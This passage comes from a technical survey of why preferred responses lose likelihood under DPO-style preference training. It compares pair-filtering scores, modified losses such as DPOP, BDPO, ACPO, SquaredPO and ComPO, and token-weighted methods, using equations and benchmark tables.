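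The SFT term prevented the drop in refusal rates. Filtering did better and raised the refusal rates more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. The average change in the log-probability of the preferred responses shows a different order:

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
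| DPO on all pairs, with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on the lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 |

Filtering reduced the fall in the likelihood of $y^+$ but did not stop it. The filtered runs still produced more refusals than the runs with an SFT term, in which the preferred responses became more likely. The pattern was the same with IPO. The likelihood of $y^+$ is therefore a poor guide to harm in this experiment. The lost probability probably went to other refusals in the filtered runs and to answers that comply in the unfiltered ones. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also reports that an SFT term largely suppresses the fall, but it has no run without the term for comparison.

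Of the benchmark's 450 prompts, 435 were usable, and 85% of those, about 370, went into training. The filtered set was 5% of that, or about 18 pairs, which is less than one batch of 32. One pass over it is therefore about one update, compared with about 12 for the full set. Training so briefly could by itself have avoided much of the damage. It would not explain why refusal rates rose, so the model must have learned something useful from the selected pairs, but a run on 18 random pairs would have made the comparison clearer.

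A simpler filter based on refusal labels might also have worked. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower CHES scores than pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals, so they probably make up most of the lowest-scoring 5%. The researchers already had the labels and could have selected these pairs without computing embeddings. The experiment supports training on pairs that clearly differ in meaning, but it does not show that CHES finds them better than the labels do.

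### Pairs that differ only in the last token

The CHES score fails completely on one kind of near-identical pair. Suppose two solutions agree word for word until the final token, which is "12" in $y^+$ and "13" in $y^-$. The model predicts every token, including the last, from the same context in both responses. The hidden embeddings are therefore identical at every position, so $H^+ = H^-$ and

$$\text{CHES} = \|H^+\|^2 - \|H^+\|^2 = 0 .$$

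The sum contains only the embeddings from which the model predicts tokens, so the final token never enters it. Both the score and the normalised score are zero whether the last tokens are "12" and "13", "No" and "Never", or "Yes" and "No".

The experiments on agreeing with a statement use single-token responses, so every pair has a score of zero, whether the lost probability went to harmless spellings or to contradictory answers.

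Setting every coefficient to 1 removes the information. For single-token responses, the original expression is $-(1 - p_a + p_b)\|h\|^2$, where $a$ is the preferred token and $b$ the rejected one. This is the negative of the output layer's upward push on the preferred token, and it becomes zero when every coefficient is 1. Razin and colleagues' theorem has a separate term for the similarity of the two tokens' output vectors, which explains how "No" can lose probability to "Yes", but the score omits that term.

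A similar problem affects pairs that differ early and then share a long template, such as JSON records. If the model predicts a bracket with probability 0.999, the true coefficient for any pair of positions that includes the bracket is at most 0.002 in size. CHES weights the bracket the same as the label that makes the record wrong. Template tokens can therefore dominate the score while contributing almost nothing to the gradient.

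Any score for a whole pair can also miss a fall in likelihood that comes from a few tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) examines the change in log-probability token by token and attributes a significant part of likelihood displacement to outliers, tokens whose log-probability drops sharply. Two pairs with the same CHES score could have very different numbers of these tokens.

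### Near-identical pairs are rare in chat data

The percentile experiment is also a weak test of what Pal and colleagues claimed, because general chat data may contain hardly any pairs with a small edit distance. The UltraFeedback responses that Huang and Goyal compared were hundreds of token edits apart on average, even when both came from the same model. The closest subset in the percentile experiment is the tenth of 5,000 pairs with the smallest normalised distances. Razin and colleagues do not say how close those pairs are, but they are unlikely to differ in only one or two words.

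If most of the pairs in this subset still differ in half their tokens, the experiment shows that a distance of 0.5 is no worse than 0.9, but it provides little evidence about a distance of 0.01. Razin and colleagues limit their conclusion to "more general settings" and accept that small edit distances can cause displacement in controlled settings.

A fair test would use only nearly identical pairs and vary where they differ, which changes the length of the shared suffix but not the edit distance. The derivations for single tokens predict that the position of the difference matters and that the predictability of the suffix matters more. Neither edit distance nor CHES measures that predictability.

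### Small distances and large reward gaps

Other researchers treat small differences as an advantage. Huang and Goyal argue that responses in a pair differ both in ways that the model should learn, such as correctness, and in ways that it should not, such as tone. Their score, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), estimates what share of the differences is worth learning:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1} .$$

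Here $r_\Delta$ is the gap between the reward model's scores for $y^+$ and $y^-$, $e_\Delta$ is the token edit distance, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. For a reward gap of 0.03, 400 edits and a log-probability difference of 50, the pair's score is $0.0075/451$, or about 0.000017. With the same reward gap but 3 edits and a log-probability difference of 2, it is $0.0075/6$, or 0.00125, about 75 times as high. A pair that differs only in a decisive error is therefore close to ideal by this score, provided that the reward model penalizes the error.

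Huang and Goyal trained three chat models with DPO on datasets with different average DCRM scores. They measured the gain on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4, using the version that corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The gain's correlation was 0.59 with DCRM, 0.43 with the reward gap, −0.51 with edit distance and −0.55 with the log-probability difference. Datasets with closer pairs tended to produce better models, but those pairs also tended to come from a single model, often the one being trained, which may help for other reasons.

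They then used the score to choose pairs from an existing pool of responses. The clearest comparison uses five responses per prompt from Mistral-7B. The usual method pairs the best response with the worst, and theirs takes the pair with the highest DCRM:

| Model in training | Pairing | Mean edit distance | Mean reward gap | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Best and worst | 526 | 0.0213 | 15.49% |
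| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Highest DCRM | 410 | 0.0179 | 17.42% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | Best and worst | 526 | 0.0213 | 19.43% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | Highest DCRM | 339 | 0.0178 | 21.73% |

Both models improved even though the average reward gap shrank, so a larger gap cannot explain the improvement. The gains were bigger when each pair combined responses from Gemma and Mistral, but the reward gap also increased in those pairs. When LLaMA-2 trained on its own responses, the win rate rose only from 22.36% to 22.41%.

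In this last setting, the reward gap mattered much more than the number of edits. When Huang and Goyal removed the reward gap from the score, and so chose pairs mainly for being close, the win rate was 14.81%, not far above the untrained model's 12.57%. They attribute this to the loss of useful differences along with useless ones. Likelihood displacement could also have contributed, and the benchmark scores cannot separate the two explanations. Removing edit distance instead raised the win rate to 24.04%, though it lowered the result on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, from 16.07% to 14.61%.

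These results contradict Pal and colleagues less directly than they seem to. Huang and Goyal measure the quality of the model's answers, while Pal and colleagues' claim is about the likelihood of $y^+$, which can fall in chat without harming those answers. Even the chosen pairs were more than 300 edits apart on average. Cutting the distance from 526 edits to 410 removes some noise from two long answers, but they are still far from a pair that differs in one token and shares hundreds.

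### How much contrast is necessary

Other studies measure contrast by quality rather than wording. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three parts by the gap between the two responses' ratings and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The smaller the gap, the worse the model did on AlpacaEval. They suggest that nearly identical responses produce unstable gradients and likelihood displacement. But responses with the same rating can have entirely different text, and changing a single digit can greatly change a response's rating. Their result is therefore evidence about pairs in which neither response is clearly better, not about pairs that share text.

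The experiment also leaves the quality of the preferred response free to vary with the gap. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, separated the two. They scored several responses to each UltraFeedback prompt with a reward model and built training sets for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When they kept the preferred responses the same and only changed the rejected ones, a larger gap had little effect:

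| Preferred responses | Average gap in reward score | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Higher quality | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| Higher quality | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| Lower quality | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| Lower quality | 4.51 | 29.2% |

When the gap was similar, better preferred responses raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. In another comparison, Pan and colleagues always used the worst response as $y^-$ and improved $y^+$ from the second-worst to the best of five levels, which raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. Weaker preferred responses may therefore cause part of the harm that Pang and colleagues found with small gaps.

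Pan and colleagues also derive the model that minimises the DPO loss when the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) .$$

If the chosen and rejected responses have the same distribution, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the solution is the reference model, so DPO has nothing to learn. They conclude that some contrast is necessary but that adding more soon stops helping.

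The formula treats each response as a separate item whose probability can change freely, so shared wording has no effect in it. If $y^+$ always gives a pressure limit of 70.0 megapascals and $y^-$ always gives 75.0 in an otherwise identical sentence, their distributions do not overlap, and the contrast is as large as it can be. A related theorem in the paper states that a response outside the data keeps its probability during training. But when Razin and colleagues trained models on "No" and "Never", "Yes" became more likely. The analysis shows what DPO would learn if responses did not affect one another, so it leaves out the interaction that makes the likelihood of $y^+$ fall.

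## Loss functions that protect the preferred response

Filtering removes near-identical pairs along with anything the model could have learned from them. Other methods keep the pairs and change the loss so that the probability of $y^+$ is less likely to fall. Most of these methods change how strongly a step raises the probability of $y^+$ or lowers that of $y^-$, but still give every token in a response the same weight.

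### DPOP

Pal and colleagues, whose 2024 paper linked falling likelihoods to small edit distances, also proposed a remedy called DPO-Positive, or DPOP. It adds a penalty that applies only while $y^+$ is less likely than under the reference model. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\Delta_\theta - \lambda \max(0, -\rho_\theta(y^+))\big) ,$$

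where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Above the reference likelihood, this is the DPO loss. Below it, the ratio of the weights on the two responses, $d_w/d_l$, jumps from 1 to $1 + \lambda/\beta$. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, multiply the penalty by $\beta$ as well, which makes the ratio $1 + \lambda$.

At the first training step $\rho_\theta(y^+)$ is zero, so the penalty has no effect. If the pair's likelihoods fall together, $y^+$ drops below its reference likelihood, and the penalty pushes it back up, switching off once it has recovered. For a single pair, DPOP therefore tends to hold $y^+$ near its starting likelihood. Cho and colleagues saw this in a toy experiment with four prompts and four possible responses to each, where DPOP left one preferred response almost exactly as likely as before. On the Reddit summaries, however, Yuan and colleagues found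 that DPOP made preferred responses steadily more likely. Spillover between pairs may explain the difference.

The penalty also doesn't set a strict lower limit on the log-probability of $y^+$, because a large enough drop in the log-probability of $y^-$ can still compensate. If $\lambda/\beta$ is 5, a drop of 6 for $y^-$ offsets a drop of 1 for $y^+$.

Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, describe an 11-billion-parameter Polish-language model that they trained on preference pairs with DPOP. They built it by duplicating layers of Mistral 7B and training the result further on Polish and English text.

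### The SFT term

Another early remedy adds an SFT term to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) .$$

A well-known early use was *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, a 2024 paper by Richard Yuanzhe Pang and others. In each round, the model writes several solutions to each problem. Each training pair for the next round combines a solution whose final answer is correct with one whose final answer is incorrect. Training should make the correct solutions more likely in absolute terms, which DPO alone does not ensure.

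Unlike DPOP's penalty, the SFT term is always active. Cho and colleagues point out that the SFT term's weight stays constant while DPO's sigmoid weight shrinks as the margin grows. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio $d_w/d_l$ grows from 21 at a margin of zero to about 85 at a margin of 20. The SFT term therefore increasingly dominates training, and it does not keep the model close to the reference.

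In one experiment, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters was trained for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. With the SFT term, the probability of $y^+$ approached 100% and that of $y^-$ approached zero, and the model moved far from the reference model. A ratio this high should at first make both responses more likely. But as $y^+$ becomes nearly certain, the gradient of $y^+$ shrinks, which raises the ratio needed to make both more likely.

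### What a higher ratio does to shared tokens

DPOP and the SFT term both increase the weight on $y^+$. The earlier worked example with 50 shared suffix tokens shows what this changes. The weight on $y^-$ stays at 1, and one other token has all the remaining probability at the diverging position:

| $d_w/d_l$ | Each suffix token in $y^+$ | Diverging token in $y^+$ | All of $y^+$ | All of $y^-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
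| 1 (DPO) | −0.06 | +0.80 | −2.20 | −13.20 |
| 3.5 | −0.01 | +1.75 | +1.25 | −4.25 |
| 5 | +0.02 | +2.32 | +3.32 | +1.12 |

At a ratio of 3.5, the shared suffix tokens in $y^+$ still become less likely, but the gain at the diverging token is larger, so $y^+$ becomes more likely as a whole. At a ratio of 5, the suffix tokens become more likely in $y^+$, but they gain even more in $y^-$, so $y^-$ also becomes more likely. No ratio in this example raises a suffix token in one response while lowering it in the other, because the two gradients for that token are parallel.

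A higher ratio thus offsets the fall without removing its cause. It also means the gradients on the shared prefix no longer cancel, so each token there gets a net upward push even though it does not distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one.

The same limit applies to reward calibration, which Chen and colleagues use to keep the ratio in the middle of the disentanglement band, about 3.5 in this example. But the method lengthened a training run on Mistral-7B only slightly, from about 11 hours to 11.4.

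### Bounding the influence of the rejected response

The ratio also rises if the loss puts less weight on $y^-$. Cho and colleagues do this with Bounded-DPO, or BDPO, which replaces the model's probability for $y^-$ with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^- \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x) .$$

The mixture can never fall below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)$, so making $y^-$ ever less likely soon stops reducing the loss. Differentiating gives the ratio

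$$\frac{d_w}{d_l} = 1 + \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)} .$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value that worked best in their tests, the ratio starts at 2. It reaches 11 when $y^-$ has lost 90% of its probability, a drop of 2.3 in log-probability, which is small for a long response. After that, BDPO mostly trains on $y^+$, much as SFT does, although the sigmoid weight still shrinks as the loss falls.

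For a single pair, BDPO also guarantees a minimum for $y^+$. If the loss never rises above its starting value, then

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^- \mid x)} \ge \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} .$$

Substituting the minimum of the mixture gives $\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \ge (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the preferred response keeps at least half its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, regardless of how much text it shares with $y^-$. This guarantee does not extend to a whole dataset, because the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises.

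BDPO weakens the downward push on shared suffix tokens instead of adding a larger upward push, but it also weakens the downward push on the wrong token by the same factor.

### ACPO

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, reduce the weight on $y^-$ once the model separates a pair well enough. They work with models that process images and text, and suspect that falling likelihoods make such models rely on common phrases instead of the image. With $r^+ = \beta\rho_\theta(y^+)$ and $r^- = \beta\rho_\theta(y^-)$, their loss is

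$$-\log \sigma(r^+ - \hat\alpha\, r^-), \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{r^+ - \delta\,(|y^+| + |y^-|)}{r^-} .$$

The training step treats $\hat\alpha$ as a constant, and the experiments keep it between 0.3 and 0.95. The target $\delta(|y^+| + |y^-|)$ grows with the length of the responses. In the usual case, where $r^-$ is negative, $\hat\alpha$ stays at its maximum until the gap $r^+ - r^-$ nears the target, then falls.

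This relaxation has almost no effect on long responses because the pair's sigmoid weight is already tiny when it begins. With $\delta = 0.1$, two 100-token responses have a target of 20. While $\hat\alpha$ is between its limits, $r^+ - \hat\alpha r^-$ equals the target exactly, so the weight is $\sigma(-20)$, or about two billionths. For two 10-token responses, the target is 2 and the weight is 0.12, so the relaxation can have an effect.

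The paper does not discuss what happens when $y^-$ is more likely than under the reference model and $r^+$ is still below the target. In that case, $\hat\alpha$ is negative before clipping and becomes 0.3, so ACPO weights $y^+$ over three times as heavily as $y^-$, although the model has not met the target. This could help $y^+$ early in training, when likelihoods often rise.

Huang and colleagues trained InternVL3-14B on about 320,000 private pairs. Some of the rejected responses were made by continuing a truncated preferred response, so they share its prefix. Under DPO, the average $r^+$ rose early and then declined to about 2, while the average $r^-$ reached −25. Under ACPO, $r^+$ ended near 10 and $r^-$ near −20. DPO therefore lost only part of its early gain, and the preferred responses were on average still more likely than under the reference model. DPOP's penalty would have been zero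 for an average pair.

### Replacing the KL divergence

DPO's loss follows from a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its reference. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, replace this measure with a general one, $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f(t_y)$, where $t_y$ is the response's probability divided by its reference probability. The loss becomes

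$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta f'(t_{y^+}) - \beta f'(t_{y^-})\big) .$$

Choosing $f(t) = t \log t$ gives DPO. Earlier work required $f$ to be convex. Pipano and colleagues show that, if the slope of $f$ has a limit as $t$ approaches zero, the derivation works exactly when that limit is minus infinity.

They then use $f$ to explain why the probability of $y^+$ falls. The loss contains only responses from the dataset, so it can also be derived from an optimization problem whose penalty covers only those responses. Suppose some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as $y^+$. Moving probability from $y^+$ to that response loses no reward and reduces the penalty until $t_{y^+}$ reaches the minimum of $f$. For $t \log t$, the minimum is at $1/e$, so in the solution $y^+$ has at most 37% of its reference probability. Avoiding this requires an $f$ with its minimum at 1 or higher,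 but they do not prove that this condition is sufficient.

For their own loss, SquaredPO, Pipano and colleagues choose $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which has its minimum at 1. Each response then contributes $\beta\rho\,e^{-\rho}$ instead of DPO's $\beta\rho$. They interpret this as a $\beta$ that grows when $y^+$ becomes less likely and so raises its probability again. But this $\beta$ also grows when $y^-$ becomes less likely, and the probability of $y^-$ usually falls further.

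Early saturation seems a better explanation. Suppose $y^+$ has not changed and the log-probability of $y^-$ has fallen by 5. With $\beta = 0.01$, the value in their experiments, the sigmoid weight is 0.49 under DPO but 0.0006 under SquaredPO, so SquaredPO nearly stops updating on the pair well before DPO does. This limits the total update from a pair, including its shared tokens, but does not direct the update towards the tokens that matter.

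When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on Reddit summaries, the likelihood of the preferred response $y^+$ still fell under SquaredPO, but by less than under DPO. Of the preferred responses whose likelihood fell in the first epoch, 99.63% became less likely in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO.

### ComPO and one-bit comparisons

Comparison-based Preference Optimization, or ComPO, does not differentiate a preference loss on the difficult pairs at all. It appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* extended it in September 2026. The procedure sets aside "noisy" pairs, whose log-probabilities under the reference model differ by at most 3, and trains on the rest with DPO. It then handles the noisy pairs as follows:

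1. Add a small random change to the model's output layer, and check whether $y^+$ became more likely and $y^-$ less likely. The answer is a single bit.
2. Repeat this 1,600 to 1,800 times with different random changes.
3. Move the output layer towards the changes that passed and away from those that failed, leaving out small entries. If no more than 20% passed, skip the update.

A small change passes if its inner product is positive with $g^+$ and negative with $g^-$, where both gradients cover only the output layer. By symmetry, the average passing change points along $g^+/\|g^+\| - g^-/\|g^-\|$, which is the direction of normalized preference optimization. ComPO therefore rebalances the two responses, as reward calibration does, and does not single out the tokens that differ.

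The share of changes that pass is the angle between the gradients divided by 360 degrees. The 20% threshold therefore excludes pairs with an angle of 72 degrees or less (a cosine of at least 0.31). In the example with 50 suffix tokens, the cosine is 0.74 and about 12% of changes would pass, so ComPO would skip the pair. A shared prefix lowers the share further. Its contribution cancels in DPO, but ComPO checks each likelihood separately, so the prefix stays in both gradients and, if it is long, makes them nearly parallel.

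Two unrelated answers can have similar log-probabilities, so ComPO's noisy pairs are not necessarily near-identical. The method therefore does little for the pairs with the most shared text unless it runs with a lower threshold.

The paper's convergence theorem does not show whether the method works either, because it assumes a hidden objective $f$ that decreases exactly when a comparison passes. Take models A, B and C. Relative to A, the log-probabilities of $y^+$ and $y^-$ change by +1 and −1 in B, and by +2 and +0.5 in C. Moving from A to B passes, so $f$ must be lower for B than for A. Moving between A and C fails in both directions, so $f$ must be equal for A and C. The same is true of B and C. Then $f$ must also be equal for A and B, which is a contradiction, so no such objective exists if the model can reach all three combinations of log-probabilities.

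The results are mostly positive. On AlpacaEval, adding ComPO raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 32.59% with ordinary DPO to 35.79%. Mistral-7B-Instruct's rate rose from 24.14% to 26.17%, but 26.17% matches the best of five runs in another experiment, and those five runs averaged 25.02%. Mistral's score on Arena-Hard fell from 14.4% to 10.5%. The paper suggests that shorter answers may explain the drop, because Arena-Hard does not correct for length.

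The 2026 extension samples responses from the current model to estimate how far it has drifted from the reference, and takes smaller steps when the drift is large. It also revisits pairs that passed the threshold. Together, these changes raised the Arena-Hard score of Gemma-3-4B-it from 57.7% to 63.7%.

### Whether a more likely $y^+$ means better answers

In ComPO's likelihood check, one update to Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised the log-probability of a preferred response from −46.761 to −46.728, making it about 3% more likely. If changes this small are typical, they are unlikely to explain a three-point gain in win rate. A benchmark tests the answers the model writes, not the likelihood it assigns to the fixed text $y^+$.

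There is still reason to worry about large falls. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, warn that suppressing the likelihoods of example responses can make a model drift from expected patterns. The SquaredPO experiment fits this warning. GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries with those of the starting model:

| Epochs | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
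|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

After one epoch, the likelihood of $y^+$ had fallen more under DPO than under SquaredPO, but DPO's summaries were no worse. After four epochs, they were much worse. SquaredPO avoided this decline but hardly improved on the starting model. Because SquaredPO saturates early, it limits every kind of change to the model, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the likelihood of $y^+$.

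Cho and colleagues compared four losses on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and on GSM8K:

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

In their 100-epoch run, the likelihood of $y^+$ fell only under DPO and rose most with the SFT term. But the SFT term gave the lowest GSM8K score, and DPOP scored slightly below DPO on IFEval with the larger model. BDPO scored highest in all three columns, but each figure comes from a single run. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the standard error of each IFEval score should be about two points.

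ACPO's results also do not consistently follow likelihood. On POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that are not in an image, InternVL3-14B scored 88.48 before training, 86.89 after DPO and 89.22 after ACPO. DPO-Shift, which multiplies the rejected term by a constant 0.95, scored 89.00 with about half of ACPO's gain in $r^+$. IPO scored 88.71 although it hardly changed $r^+$. With the 8-billion-parameter model, however, IPO scored below DPO.

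The refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues most clearly separates the likelihood of $y^+$ from the desired behavior. Training on filtered data produced more refusals than adding an SFT term did, even though $y^+$ became less likely, probably because other refusals gained the lost probability. Similarly, in mathematics, a correct solution can lose probability to another wording of the same solution.

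## Weighting the tokens that make the difference

DPOP, BDPO and the SFT term change how strongly training pushes on a whole response. Token-weighted losses change the push on each token separately. Let $q_k$ be the change in one token's log-probability from the reference model to the model in training:

$$q_k = \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}) .$$

The weighted loss is then

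$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta^w_\theta), \qquad \Delta^w_\theta = \sum_k w^+_k\, q^+_k - \sum_k w^-_k\, q^-_k .$$

Setting every weight to 1 gives DPO. If training treats the weights as constants, each token's gradient is multiplied by its weight. The weights also change the margin inside the sigmoid, and therefore how soon the pair's gradient fades. Dutulescu and colleagues note that the weighted loss no longer follows exactly from the reward problem behind DPO, because a weighted sum of token terms is not the log-ratio of two probability distributions.

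### Weights on a shared prefix

A token in the shared prefix has the same gradient $g$ in both responses, so the weighted loss leaves

$$(w^+ - w^-)\,g .$$

If the two weights are equal, the terms still cancel, so doubling the prefix weights on both sides or setting them to zero changes neither the gradient nor the margin.

Applying a weight $w$ only to the rejected side leaves a gradient term $(1-w)\,g$, which raises the probability of the prefix. This term is the SFT gradient on the prefix, scaled by $(1-w)$, $\beta$ and the sigmoid weight. DPO lacks this direct signal on prefix tokens. Unlike an ordinary SFT term, the signal shrinks as the weighted margin grows.

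The prefix also contributes to the margin. Suppose $w = 0.5$ and the prefix has 100 tokens. If training raises each token's log-probability by 0.1, the weighted margin grows by 5, even though the model separates the two responses no better than before. A one-sided loss can therefore improve just by making the shared text more likely.

Applying the weight to the preferred response instead reverses the sign. With $w = 0.5$ on $y^+$ only, the remainder is $-0.5\,g$, so training lowers the probability of the prefix.

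### A test of one-sided weights

Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared all three arrangements in *TD-DPO*. They trained models for Chinese-language therapy dialogues with autistic children, where a model should neither agree with a child's false statements nor follow the child off the subject. In the 912 training pairs, most of the difference between the two responses came from GPT-4.1 editing one into the other.

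TD-DPO aligns the two texts by repeatedly finding their longest common substring, and marks everything else as different. In the rejected response, differing tokens get a weight of 2 and shared tokens a weight of 0.5. All tokens in the preferred response keep a weight of 1. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 182 test dialogues:

| Where the weights apply | Remainder on a shared prefix | Answers without sycophancy | Mean length in tokens | Repeated four-token sequences |
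|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (DPO) | 0 | 86.81% | 17.76 | 4.13% |
| $y^-$ only (TD-DPO) | $+0.5\,g$ | 92.31% | 7.75 | 0.33% |
| Both responses | 0 | 90.11% | 11.00 | 1.41% |
| $y^+$ only | $-0.5\,g$ | 80.77% | 17.16 | 5.28% |
| Both, with shared tokens at 0 | 0 | 87.91% | 9.32 | 0.45% |

Among the three versions that use weights of 2 and 0.5, the results follow the sign of the remainder. Lai and colleagues attribute the poor result of weighting $y^+$ alone to overly strong updates to the preferred response. A better explanation seems to be that this version halves the upward push on shared tokens in $y^+$ but leaves the downward push in $y^-$ at full strength.

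The same calculation applies to the shared suffix. In the earlier worked example with 50 suffix tokens, DPO lowered the log-probability of $y^+$ by 2.20. With TD-DPO's weights, it rises by 0.22 instead, but if the same weights are applied only to $y^+$, it falls by 2.32.

The end-of-sequence token, which marks where the model should stop, may matter more than the other suffix tokens. It ends every response, so the two responses in a pair share it even when they share nothing else. Lai and colleagues found that DPO made the model much less likely to stop where the reference answer ends. As a result, the model wrote long, repetitive answers. TD-DPO kept the probability of stopping there close to its level after SFT.

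The last row supports this account, since removing shared tokens from the loss eliminated most of the repetition. Because TD-DPO gave more correct answers than the fully masked version, Lai and colleagues also infer that shared tokens are useful anchors. The supervised push that one-sided weights leave on shared text could explain the additional correct answers.

The differences in accuracy are small. TD-DPO beat the two-sided version by four answers out of 182. The pairs are also a weak example of near-identical text. The responses average 13 to 16 characters, and their edit-distance similarity averages only 37%, so any shared prefix can be at most a few tokens long.

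### Masks from token frequency

A simpler approach sets weights by token frequency, without comparing the two responses. Saini and colleagues count the tokens in 4,000 training pairs and find about 50 vocabulary entries that each make up more than 0.2% of the total, mostly function words, punctuation and formatting marks. Their method, Anisotropic DPO (ADPO), gives these tokens a weight of zero in both responses, though the model still receives them as context.

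Depending on the tokenizer, the masked entries make up 36% to 41% of held-out responses and 47% to 52% of the overlap between paired responses. Because the mask is the same on both sides, the gradients from a shared prefix still cancel. After the difference, ADPO masks the common words but still applies a gradient to rarer ones.

Frequency can also be a bad guide to which token matters. One published mask, for the Qwen2.5 tokenizer, contains the digits 0 to 5, and this tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. If two solutions differ only in that one ends in "12" and the other in "13", the mask removes the only tokens that differ. It also removes the end marker, so the pair produces no gradient.

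On AlpacaEval, ADPO raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 50.43% with DPO to 53.06%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 49.72% to 52.78%. The choice of threshold was critical:

| Entries masked | AlpacaEval win rate, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 50.43% |
| About 25 | 48.15% |
| About 50 | 53.06% |
| About 100 | 42.70% |

Masking the 25 most common words did worse than DPO, though it should have produced part of the gain if common words were simply noise. The improvement appeared at only one of three thresholds, so it may partly be luck. A control that masked 50 random vocabulary entries scored 50.18%, but random entries from a large vocabulary rarely occur in a response, so this mask removes very little.

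SparsePO, a method from 2024, learns its masks during training. A penalty on the size of the mask weights pushes many of them towards zero. Saini and colleagues measured win rates with SparsePO of 51.40% for Llama and 51.10% for Qwen, both between the rates for DPO and ADPO. A learned mask avoids the hand-picked threshold, but a mask trained on the preference loss can lower that loss by favouring whichever tokens are easiest to separate.

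### Weights from two contrasting models

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *TIS-DPO*, estimate how good each token is from two additional language models, one that leans towards preferred answers and one that leans towards rejected ones. The weight is

$$w_t = k \exp\!\left(\mu \cdot \text{clamp}\!\left(\log \frac{\pi_{\text{good}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{bad}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\, L,\, U\right)\right) ,$$

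where the clamp limits the log-ratio to the range from $L$ to $U$. The constant $\mu$ is positive for $y^+$ and negative for $y^-$. A token that the good model favours therefore gets a large weight in the preferred response and a small one in the rejected response. The full loss also has a weighted KL term for each response.

The change of sign means a shared prefix doesn't cancel. With $k = 1$, $\mu = \pm 1$ and the KL terms ignored, a prefix token with a log-ratio of 0.5 has a weight of 1.65 in $y^+$ and 0.61 in $y^-$, which leaves $+1.04\,g$. If the log-ratio is −0.5, the weights swap and the remainder is $-1.04\,g$.

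TIS-DPO thus raises the probability of prefix tokens that the good model favours and lowers the probability of those that the bad model favours. The pair contains no information about which prefix tokens are good. That information comes from whatever shaped the two models, including other pairs, so mistakes in those models carry over to the prefix.

Liu, Bai and colleagues tried three ways of making the two models: giving one model contrasting prompts, running SFT separately on preferred and rejected responses, and running DPO once normally and once with the labels swapped. The last worked best, but it requires two DPO runs before the main one.

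### Weights from gradient alignment

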